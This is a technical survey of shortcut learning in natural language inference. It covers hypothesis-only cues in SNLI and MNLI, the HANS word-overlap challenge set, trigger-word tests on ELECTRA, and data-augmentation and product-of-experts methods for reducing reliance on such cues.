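RoBERTa did much better than the older models on hard items, but it still made about 15 times as many errors on them as on easy ones. High scores on the full test set don't show this gap. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports about 91.6% on SNLI for a fine-tuned model with only 0.8 billion weights, but it still cites the 2018 finding as a reason to test on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model.

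An "easy" item may contain no cue, because fastText also guesses some labels correctly by luck. Suppose that a share *g* of SNLI items contain a cue that reveals the label, and that fastText gets a third of the rest right by chance. Then *g* + (1 − *g*)/3 = 0.67, so *g* is about one half. On this rough estimate, a quarter of SNLI's easy items contain no usable cue. For matched MNLI, the same method gives a *g* of about 31%, and over two fifths of the easy items are lucky guesses.

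### Whether models use the cues

Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the drop that NLI models rely heavily on these cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that this does not follow. A classifier without the premise must use cues in the hypothesis, but a model that gets both sentences could answer the same items by relating them. It could learn to do so even from training examples whose hypotheses give away the label.

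The drop could also occur because the hard items are harder for other reasons, such as having more disputable labels. An experiment by Ignatev and colleagues supports this. They built a system in which one model draws a picture of the premise and GPT-4o labels the hypothesis from the picture. The system was not fine-tuned on SNLI, yet it scored 15.9 points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones, almost the same drop as RoBERTa's. It struggled mostly with neutral hypotheses, because a picture has to show details that a sentence can leave open. When GPT-4o was given the premise as text, also without fine-tuning, it scored 96.3% on the easy items and 85.6% on the hard ones.

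Better evidence comes from changing one part of an item and keeping the rest fixed.

| Change | If the model relates the sentences | If it relies on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the premise so that a different label becomes correct | it gives the new label | it keeps the old label |
| Replace the premise with an unrelated one | it answers "neutral" | it keeps the old label |
| Add a telltale word to the hypothesis, keeping the correct label | it keeps the label | it switches to the word's usual label |

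Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote SNLI premises by hand so that the label changed but the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose items whose label a simple model had guessed correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words of both sentences without their order. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is entailed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get nearly all 300 edited items wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% right, compared with 16% for a model that uses only the words and short phrases in the two sentences.

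RoBERTa did worst on items that had changed from neutral to entailment, with 42% accuracy. Wording typical of neutral hypotheses may still have led it to predict "neutral" when the premise supported them. The figure is imprecise because there were only 50 items of each kind, but it is far below the 76% to 90% for the other five changes. The experiment shows that RoBERTa does not ignore the premise, but it does not rule out an effect of the cues.

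Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the second change. They took items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another item, and counted how often the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might get the premise "The dog barked." Transformers fine-tuned on MNLI changed their label in only 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Those fine-tuned on RTE, where a hypothesis-only classifier gains much less, changed it in 97% to 100%. Strong cues did not always make models ignore the rest of the input. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models given only part of the input also scored very high, but models trained on full inputs changed their answer about 98% of the time.

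The NLI results are compatible if a model uses the premise when the premise bears on the hypothesis and otherwise falls back on the hypothesis's wording. Ignatev and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy items but only 28.1% of the hard ones. The gap was much smaller for the picture-based system, at 45.5% against 37.0%, although its drop from easy to hard items with real premises had been as large as RoBERTa's. The size of that drop is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on cues.

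Results from removing the premise altogether are harder to interpret. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) reports that BERT and RoBERTa lose more accuracy than fastText and ESIM when the premise is missing, and takes this as a sign of robustness. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model may also behave oddly in this test because it was never trained on hypotheses alone.

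Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI when they used random premises, because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. Two photo captions about a man often contradict each other if one assumes he is the same man.

On MNLI, training on extra examples fixed the failure. Elazar and colleagues added a copy of each entailment and contradiction example with a random premise and the label "neutral". T5-large, a transformer that outputs its answer as text, then changed its answer in 99.7% of cases, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. This suggests a weakness in the dataset, which contains hardly any unrelated pairs because people wrote the hypotheses with the premise in front of them. The added data enlarged the training set by about two thirds, far more than the small amount used in inoculation. The fix may also be shallow, since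 a model could pass the test by answering "neutral" whenever the two sentences share few words.

### What a hard split leaves in

A hard split removes only the cues that its classifier detects, and fastText is a weak classifier. On MNLI, a hypothesis-only T5 model reached 61.7% in Elazar and colleagues' experiments, about eight points more than fastText. *HypoNLI* (2020) also suggests that cues remain. It tested BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and three older models on its own hard sets, which proved more difficult than the original ones.

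Filtering out examples that contain cues can even create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing all contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would indicate that the label is not contradiction. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

A hypothesis-only classifier, however strong, cannot find a cue that depends on both sentences. Suppose an item is an entailment exactly when a certain word occurs in both sentences or in neither. If the word occurs in half of the premises and, independently, half of the hypotheses, then neither sentence alone provides any information about the label, but a trivial rule that checks both sentences solves every item. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with patterns that no classifier can detect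 from one part of the input, then looked for such patterns in SNLI. Adding a few trivial patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model allowed it to solve 15% of the items previously considered hard.

Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Ignatev and colleagues ranked the hypotheses for each premise by overlap, then assigned entailment to the one with the most overlap, neutral to the middle one and contradiction to the one with the least. This rule scored 39.1% on easy items and 44.6% on hard ones. They infer that the hard set may be more open to this shortcut, but each set has fewer than 300 items, so the 5.5-point difference could be chance.

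### Trigger words in SNLI

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* tests the third kind of change, adding a telltale word to the hypothesis, on an ELECTRA-small model fine-tuned on SNLI to 89% accuracy. To find these words, called triggers, a search procedure put "the" in front of many hypotheses with the same label, then repeatedly replaced it with the word that seemed most likely to push a model towards a chosen wrong label. The search ran on ESIM, but the triggers also worked on ELECTRA. They included "nobody" and "no" for entailments, "cats" and "cat" for neutral items, and "joyously" and "celebrating" for contradictions. In SNLI, 96% of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions. Random words from SNLI's vocabulary served as a control.

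| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.2% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| With a random word in front | 71.2% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| With a trigger in front | 25.8% | 25.8% | 83.6% |
| Unchanged, after fine-tuning | 88.9% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| With a trigger, after fine-tuning | 90.1% | 87.5% | 92.0% |

The neutral items provide the clearest evidence. Adding a random word to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by less than three points, but with a trigger word, accuracy fell by 61 points and ELECTRA labelled 74% of the items contradictions. The entailment result is harder to interpret because any added word can make a hypothesis claim something new, and random words alone lowered accuracy by 19 points. "Nobody" or "no" may also change the meaning. One altered hypothesis begins "nobody a woman makes a purchase", which a human reader might well take for a denial.

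Contradictions lost only seven points. The study's explanation is that they already contain many telltale words, which one extra word cannot outweigh. The five most frequent such words occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. These totals match Poliak and colleagues' list. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing contradictions with and without such words. A simpler possibility is that the model relates the two sentences. A hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so with "joyously" in front, so such a model would still label it a contradiction.

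To fix this, the study fine-tuned ELECTRA for one epoch on 6,000 training items, about 1% of SNLI, half of which contained triggers. This closed the performance gap and lowered performance on the unchanged items by less than two points for any label. Under the inoculation scheme, this is Outcome 1, a dataset weakness. But the triggers were in the same position in training and testing, so ELECTRA may have learned only to ignore an odd first word. The study did not test new triggers or report whether accuracy on the hard split improved.

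### Filtering a new dataset

Dataset builders can try to remove cues before anyone trains on the data. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of cultural knowledge from eight Southeast Asian countries. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. The hypothesis that he bought a bedding item is a contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

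GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules aimed at the known cues. The hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not simply add "not", and neutral hypotheses could not contain words like "might". A pair then had to get past two filters:

1. A simple classifier, trained on the words of the English pairs, had to get the label wrong.
2. DeBERTa-v3, a strong fine-tuned encoder, had to get it wrong as well.

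Only 492 of 23,712 pairs passed at first. GPT-5.2 rewrote the others under stricter instructions, and three more rounds each added between 0.8% and 1.3%. Pairs that passed without rewriting went into a "normal" set, and rewritten pairs went into a "hard" set. The final normal set has 1,443 items, and the hard set has 717.

Chomphooyod and colleagues checked the result with two guessing rules. The scores are weighted F1, which combines two proportions for each label, the share of answers with that label that are correct and the share of items with that label that the rule labels correctly.

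| Guessing rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most word overlap means entailment, least means neutral | 57.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| Longest hypothesis means entailment, shortest means neutral | 51.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |

Filtering substantially weakened the overlap cue only in the hard set, where guessing by length became slightly more successful. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the large share of entailments among the rewritten items. The length cue also runs in the opposite direction from SNLI's, where entailments are short, so a check designed around crowdworkers' habits could miss the patterns in GPT-5.2's writing.

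The second filter uses DeBERTa, which takes both sentences as input, so it removes pairs that the model solved by relating the sentences as well as pairs it solved through shortcuts. Pairs with a wrong label tend to remain. Native speakers reviewed every item and changed 8.9% of the labels. Averaged over 17 models, F1 on the English text fell from 84.1 on the normal set to 70.9 on the hard set. Much of that drop may come from the models' lack of cultural knowledge, since many hard items never name the thing they are about.

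Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted two LLMs with the hypothesis alone. On the English normal set, both had a weighted F1 of about 21. The researchers take this as evidence against simple cues, because random guessing would give 33. However, a low score could also come from mostly answering "neutral", which is sensible when there is no premise. Always answering "neutral" on three equally common labels gives a weighted F1 of only 17. The LLMs also weren't trained on SEA-NLI, so they couldn't learn patterns specific to it, whereas the 2018 classifiers were trained on SNLI and MNLI. A comparable test of SEA-NLI would train a classifier on some of its hypotheses and test it on the rest.

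## HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Word overlap is the best-studied cue that depends on both sentences. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues tested whether models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever the overlap is complete. Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of pairs with complete overlap, and in half of them the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

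The "word overlap" stress test lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap will miss entailments. The same model will make the opposite error on HANS, predicting entailment where there is none.

### Three versions of the rule

HANS targets three rules, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each predicts entailment under a different condition:

- The lexical overlap heuristic applies when the hypothesis contains only words from the premise, in any order.
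- The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- The constituent heuristic applies when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

| Heuristic | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
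| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

The rules are nested, since a clause of the premise is an unbroken stretch of it, and an unbroken stretch contains only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each rule. The last column is derived from their counts.

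| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

The overlap row includes the subsequence pairs. Without them, 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs remain, so the rule still gives the correct label for 82% of the hypotheses that reorder or skip words.

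The 261 pairs that contradict the rule are also weaker evidence against it than they appear. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. Excluding these 133 pairs, the overlap rule is right for 94% of the pairs it applies to (2,158 of 2,286).

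MNLI contains some pairs that require attention to grammar, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency," but they are rare. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, count 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, presumably because they match words more loosely. Even that is less than 0.2% of the training set.

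### BERT's scores on HANS

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic. The heuristic is right for the pairs produced by five of them and wrong for the pairs produced by the other five. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. No pair for a broader heuristic also fits a narrower one.

Any noun in the core vocabulary makes a plausible subject or object for any of the verbs, so a model cannot reject a reversed sentence for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." Some verbs, such as "believed", can be followed by either a noun phrase or a clause. McCoy and colleagues used such a verb only if it occurred at least 50 times in MNLI with each.

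HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but most readers would assume not, so "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled either neutral or contradiction. A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. Random guessing among the three would score about 67% on the non-entailed pairs. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, scored far below 67% on these pairs.

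| Heuristic | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Merging the two labels before training instead of afterwards made little difference. ESIM and the decomposable attention model did even worse than BERT, scoring at most 3% on any group of non-entailed pairs. SPINN, which combines words along the branches of a parse tree, scored 11% on the constituent pairs and 6% on the subsequence pairs, where it did slightly better than BERT.

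BERT failed more often on some sentence structures than on others. Within the lexical overlap group, it scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, but 39% on pairs like the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists." Within the constituent group, the premise "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" entails neither of its clauses. On such pairs, BERT scored 50% when the hypothesis was the clause after "unless" and 0% when it was the main clause. A model that had learned what "unless" means should get both right, so BERT may have learned only an exception to the shortcut for clauses that follow certain words.

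HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Some templates produce sentences that readers easily misparse, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived." But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the overlap rule that misleads models is unlikely to explain their mistakes. The 76% covers only the more careful participants, because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 people for missing at least one simple control question.

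### Retraining with HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, added them to MNLI and trained all four models again. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This resembles Outcome 1 in the inoculation scheme, a dataset weakness. However, the new pairs made up about 8% of the training set, far more than inoculation uses, and the models trained on them together with MNLI instead of afterwards.

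The decomposable attention model has a weakness in the model itself, which ignores word order. It treats "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as the same input. After retraining, it still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

A perfect score on familiar templates is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on HANS pairs, and all the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. They did the same with PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The PAWS questions are longer and more varied than the HANS sentences, and accuracy on them rose slowly, reaching only about 90% with all 11,990 training pairs.

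To test whether BERT was memorising templates, McCoy and colleagues trained it on MNLI plus examples from 24 of the 30 templates, then tested it on the other six. They repeated this five times, withholding different templates each time. For six constructions, they withheld the entailed and non-entailed templates together. The table gives BERT's accuracy on these six constructions after training on MNLI alone and after training on MNLI plus the 24 other templates.

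| Withheld construction | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, reordered or skipped words | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause, reordered or skipped words | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" or "remembered" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
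| Main clause next to "unless" or "although" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

The first three rows show real transfer, because BERT could now tell entailed from non-entailed pairs in constructions that were missing from the added data. The "unless" result does not show this, because BERT had switched from generally accepting both "unless" and "because" pairs to rejecting almost all of them. The "because" pairs are entailments, since if someone did something because the banker ran, then the banker ran.

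BERT failed on whichever kind of passive the added data left out. When the added data contained only non-entailed passives, accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to predict non-entailment for every passive premise. When the data contained only entailed passives, accuracy on non-entailed ones stayed at 0%.

With both entailed and non-entailed examples in the training data, BERT scored 100% on passives, but it could have done so by checking only whether both sentences start with the same noun, without working out who did what. In the entailed template, "The authors were supported by the tourists" becomes "The tourists supported the authors," so the first nouns differ. In the non-entailed template, "The senators were helped by the managers" becomes "The senators helped the managers," so they match.

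McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives from an earlier dataset by Dasgupta and colleagues. For example, if the cat is not nastier than the dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparatives and uses different words. Training on the full set of HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed comparatives of both lengths stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long sentences benefited less because most HANS sentences are short.

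The retraining thus weakened BERT's general rule that overlap means entailment, as well as teaching it a list of templates. But a new shortcut sometimes replaced that rule, depending on the constructions and sentence lengths in the added data.

### One hundred runs of the same model

BERT's original score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times with different random seeds in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the items. But the runs differed widely on the non-entailed parts of HANS.

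| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The 2019 test therefore happened to use a run that scored below average on the overlap pairs. As on the numerical stress test, the spread is partly due to similar items, since the non-entailed overlap group has only five templates. Comparing two encoders on one run each therefore means little. MNLI scores do not help to pick a good run, because they are nearly identical across runs.

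McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that small accidents in training decide which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared the models' positions on the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. According to the summary in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lie in one basin, or low region, of this surface, and those that failed lie in another. The better models use grammatical features, while the others treat a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The models therefore vary partly because they learned different strategies, although even the best run got barely more than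 half of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

### A few hundred reordered sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations for BERT's failure. Under "representational inadequacy", BERT lacks the necessary grammatical information. Under "missed connection", BERT has the information, but MNLI contains too few examples that link it to inference. If the second explanation is correct, a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

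In their most successful method, they took an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a new premise. The new hypothesis was the same sentence with subject and object swapped: "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." They labelled every such pair neutral. A few labels were probably wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" suggests that the seller met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount.

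Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised average accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 71%. Adding 101 pairs raised it only to 46%, and adding 1,215 raised it to 73%. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no reliable effect, so the improvement depended on the grammatical change in the added pairs.

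Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose much less, from 57% to 62% with 1,215 added pairs. None of the added pairs was an entailment, and the retrained models predicted entailment less often even when it was correct. Averaging the scores on entailed and non-entailed pairs corrects for this shift, because a model that always gives the same answer averages 50%. The table gives this average for the largest set.

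| HANS pairs | Non-entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, overlap group | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clauses, overlap group | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunctions, overlap group | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives, overlap group | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
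| All constituent pairs | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

The results for prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the missed connection explanation. The added pairs came from ordinary MNLI sentences and had no HANS vocabulary, yet BERT became much better at identifying who did what in constructions that they did not target. By this measure, it hardly improved on the subsequence and constituent pairs. On passives, BERT predicted entailment less often but did not get better at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

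Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a good representation of passives. Adding 1,215 passive sentences to the training data did not help, and accuracy on non-entailed passives was only 1%. BERT scored 100% after training on HANS-like passives, but this does not refute their explanation, because the model could easily predict the label from the first noun.

Some of the lost accuracy on entailed pairs was avoidable. When Min and colleagues used a mixture of 405 swapped and passive sentences, some of them labelled entailment, BERT scored 64% on non-entailed overlap pairs and 92% on entailed ones. Its average of 78% was slightly better than the 75% it scored with 1,215 swaps alone.

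### Missing data or missing ability

Tu and colleagues tested the role of the training data by removing the non-entailed MNLI pairs with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The models' success on HANS therefore depended on the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

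BERT also takes longer to learn the exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. For non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap, the training loss took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Training can therefore end before the exceptions have had their full effect if it stops after three passes, as it did for McCoy, Min and Linzen, or when MNLI accuracy no longer improves.

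Pretraining matters as well as data, because a model needs some prior knowledge of language to generalize from so few exceptions. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the same MNLI pairs without pretraining it first, it scored 49.9% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for the pretrained version.

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) compared encoders of different sizes fine-tuned on MNLI. They ran the experiment once with a widely used training program and once with their own. The table gives average accuracy on all of HANS, where 50% is chance, alongside the results from Tu and colleagues. The MNLI scores come from the widely used program. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses its weights in every layer.

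| Encoder | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program | HANS, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 29 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 | – |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 | – |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 77.1 |
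| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 | – |

Larger encoders did better on HANS, but only above a certain size. BERT-medium scored three points higher than BERT-small on MNLI but no higher on HANS. Size was not the only factor, since ALBERT-base did well with only 11 million parameters. RoBERTa-base has the same design as BERT-base but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, and it scored higher with every training program.

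The details of training made a large difference to BERT-base's score on HANS. It scored 54% with one program and 69% with the other, while its MNLI accuracy was about 84% with both. Bhargava and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the model's design, which was the same in both cases.

A few hundred training examples largely fix BERT-base's failure on simple reorderings, so missing data explains most of that failure. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for passives and for the subsequence and constituent pairs, where the same examples helped little. The encoders also differ greatly after training on identical data, so the number of examples a model needs depends on its pretraining.

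### Encoders since 2025

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, again fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, three times each. BERT averaged 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa 74.5%. RoBERTa correctly labelled 81% of the non-entailed overlap pairs, but only 30% of the subsequence pairs and 41% of the constituent pairs. Its accuracy on entailed pairs remained above 97%. RoBERTa has thus largely stopped treating reordered words as entailment, but it still usually treats a phrase copied directly from the premise as entailed. Training methods that need no HANS examples, such as product of experts, raise both models' scores somewhat.

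Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for the overlap shortcut in ordinary MNLI text. An LLM rewrote pairs to remove a suspected cue, such as high overlap, while keeping the correct label, and another LLM checked the result. Removing overlap lowered the probability of entailment for both BERT and RoBERTa. Many rewrites removed several cues at once, so the results do not isolate the exact effect of overlap, but they suggest that the shortcut affects predictions on natural sentences as well as on templates.

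Factors other than overlap also push these models towards "entailment". In the 2021 study, Bhargava and colleagues misspelled words in the MNLI training pairs that were hardest for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. This reduced the exact matches between premise and hypothesis, so a simple overlap rule should have produced fewer "entailment" answers. Instead, accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. One of their explanations is that the models default to entailment when they cannot recognise anything more specific.

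Different training data can also help. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) trained DeBERTa-large on ANLI instead of MNLI, and it scored 79.1% on HANS. A version that first judged the hypothesis against each sentence of the premise scored 83.1%.

Another version labelled each word of the premise as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither, and derived its answer from those labels. It did about as well as the others on ANLI but scored only 33.0% on HANS. Popovič and Färber take this as a sign of shallow heuristics. But overlap alone cannot explain the low score, because a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%, so this version must have made many errors on entailed pairs too.

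If BERT fails because it does not use sentence structure, supplying that structure directly might help. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tried this in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* using Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of who did what to whom. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI in four ways, with ten runs each.

| Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 84% | 52% |
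| Text plus the graph written out as text | 83% | 47% |
| Text plus a separate encoding of the graph | 84% | 49% |
| Written-out graph only | 74% | 51% |

None of the graphs helped. The model that received only graphs answered "entailment" for 98.3% of HANS pairs, compared with 94.7% for the text-only model. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* suggests in its appendix that BERT may have learned to count shared letters instead of shared words. The graphs use a letter for each person or event, so two sentences about the same people share most of their letters even if the roles are reversed. Combining graphs with text instead led BERT to reject many true entailments.

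This fits the missed connection explanation, since training on MNLI does little to make a model use the structure, even when the input states it explicitly. But BERT's pretraining did not include such graphs, and Min, Yang and Wein checked only a small sample of the automatically produced graphs for errors. They also fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, and note that training for more than ten improved HANS accuracy with every kind of input.

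## Training against the overlap shortcut without HANS examples

The swapped sentences and HANS-like templates were written with prior knowledge of which pairs BERT got wrong. Other methods leave MNLI unchanged and adjust how much each pair contributes to training, so that the few pairs that contradict the overlap rule count for more.

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train two models. A simple bias model sees only the suspected cue, such as how many words the sentences share, and learns to predict the label from it. The main model, BERT, then trains on the same pairs in combination with the bias model. For each label *j*, the program multiplies the main model's probability *pⱼ* by the bias model's probability *bⱼ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

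combined probability of label *j* = *pⱼbⱼ* / Σₖ *pₖbₖ*.

During training, the program combines the main model's and the bias model's probabilities for each label by adding their logarithms and applying softmax. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's combined probability, and training changes only the main model's weights. At test time, the main model predicts the label without the bias model.

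The product follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption. Let *c* be the label, *o* the overlap and *r* everything else about the pair. If *o* and *r* are independent once the label is known, then

*p*(*c* | *o*, *r*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *r*) × *p*(*o* | *c*, *r*) = *p*(*c* | *r*) × *p*(*o* | *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *r*) × *p*(*c* | *o*) / *p*(*c*).

The middle step uses the assumption, and the other two use Bayes' rule. MNLI's labels are equally common, so *p*(*c*) drops out. The bias model supplies *p*(*c* | *o*), which leaves the main model to supply *p*(*c* | *r*), the probability of each label given everything except overlap. Nobody can write out a sentence pair without its overlap, so the main model has to learn *p*(*c* | *r*) indirectly, through the product.

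Suppose the bias model gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each whenever every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and BERT starts at one third for each label. One such pair, from Tu and colleagues, has the premise "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" and the hypothesis "The doctor mentioned the manager", which is an entailment. BERT alone would have a loss of 1.10 on this pair, but the combined probability from BERT and the bias model is 90%, so the loss is only 0.11.

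The effect on BERT's weights shrinks too. For a softmax output, the upward push on a label's score is 1 minus the label's probability if the label is correct, and the negative of that probability if the label is wrong. The table gives this push for the entailment score.

| Pair with complete overlap | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is entailment | +0.67 | +0.10 |
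| Correct label is neutral | −0.33 | −0.90 |
| Average of nine entailed pairs and one neutral pair | +0.57 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the nine entailed pairs outweigh the exception, and BERT learns that overlap means entailment. When BERT's probabilities are multiplied by the bias model's, the opposing effects of the nine pairs and the exception on BERT cancel. To lower the loss further, BERT must use something that distinguishes the exception from the other nine. The combined probability of neutral exceeds that of entailment only if BERT's own probability for neutral is more than 18 times its probability for entailment, so BERT must become very confident about the exception, and it keeps that confidence when the bias model is removed.

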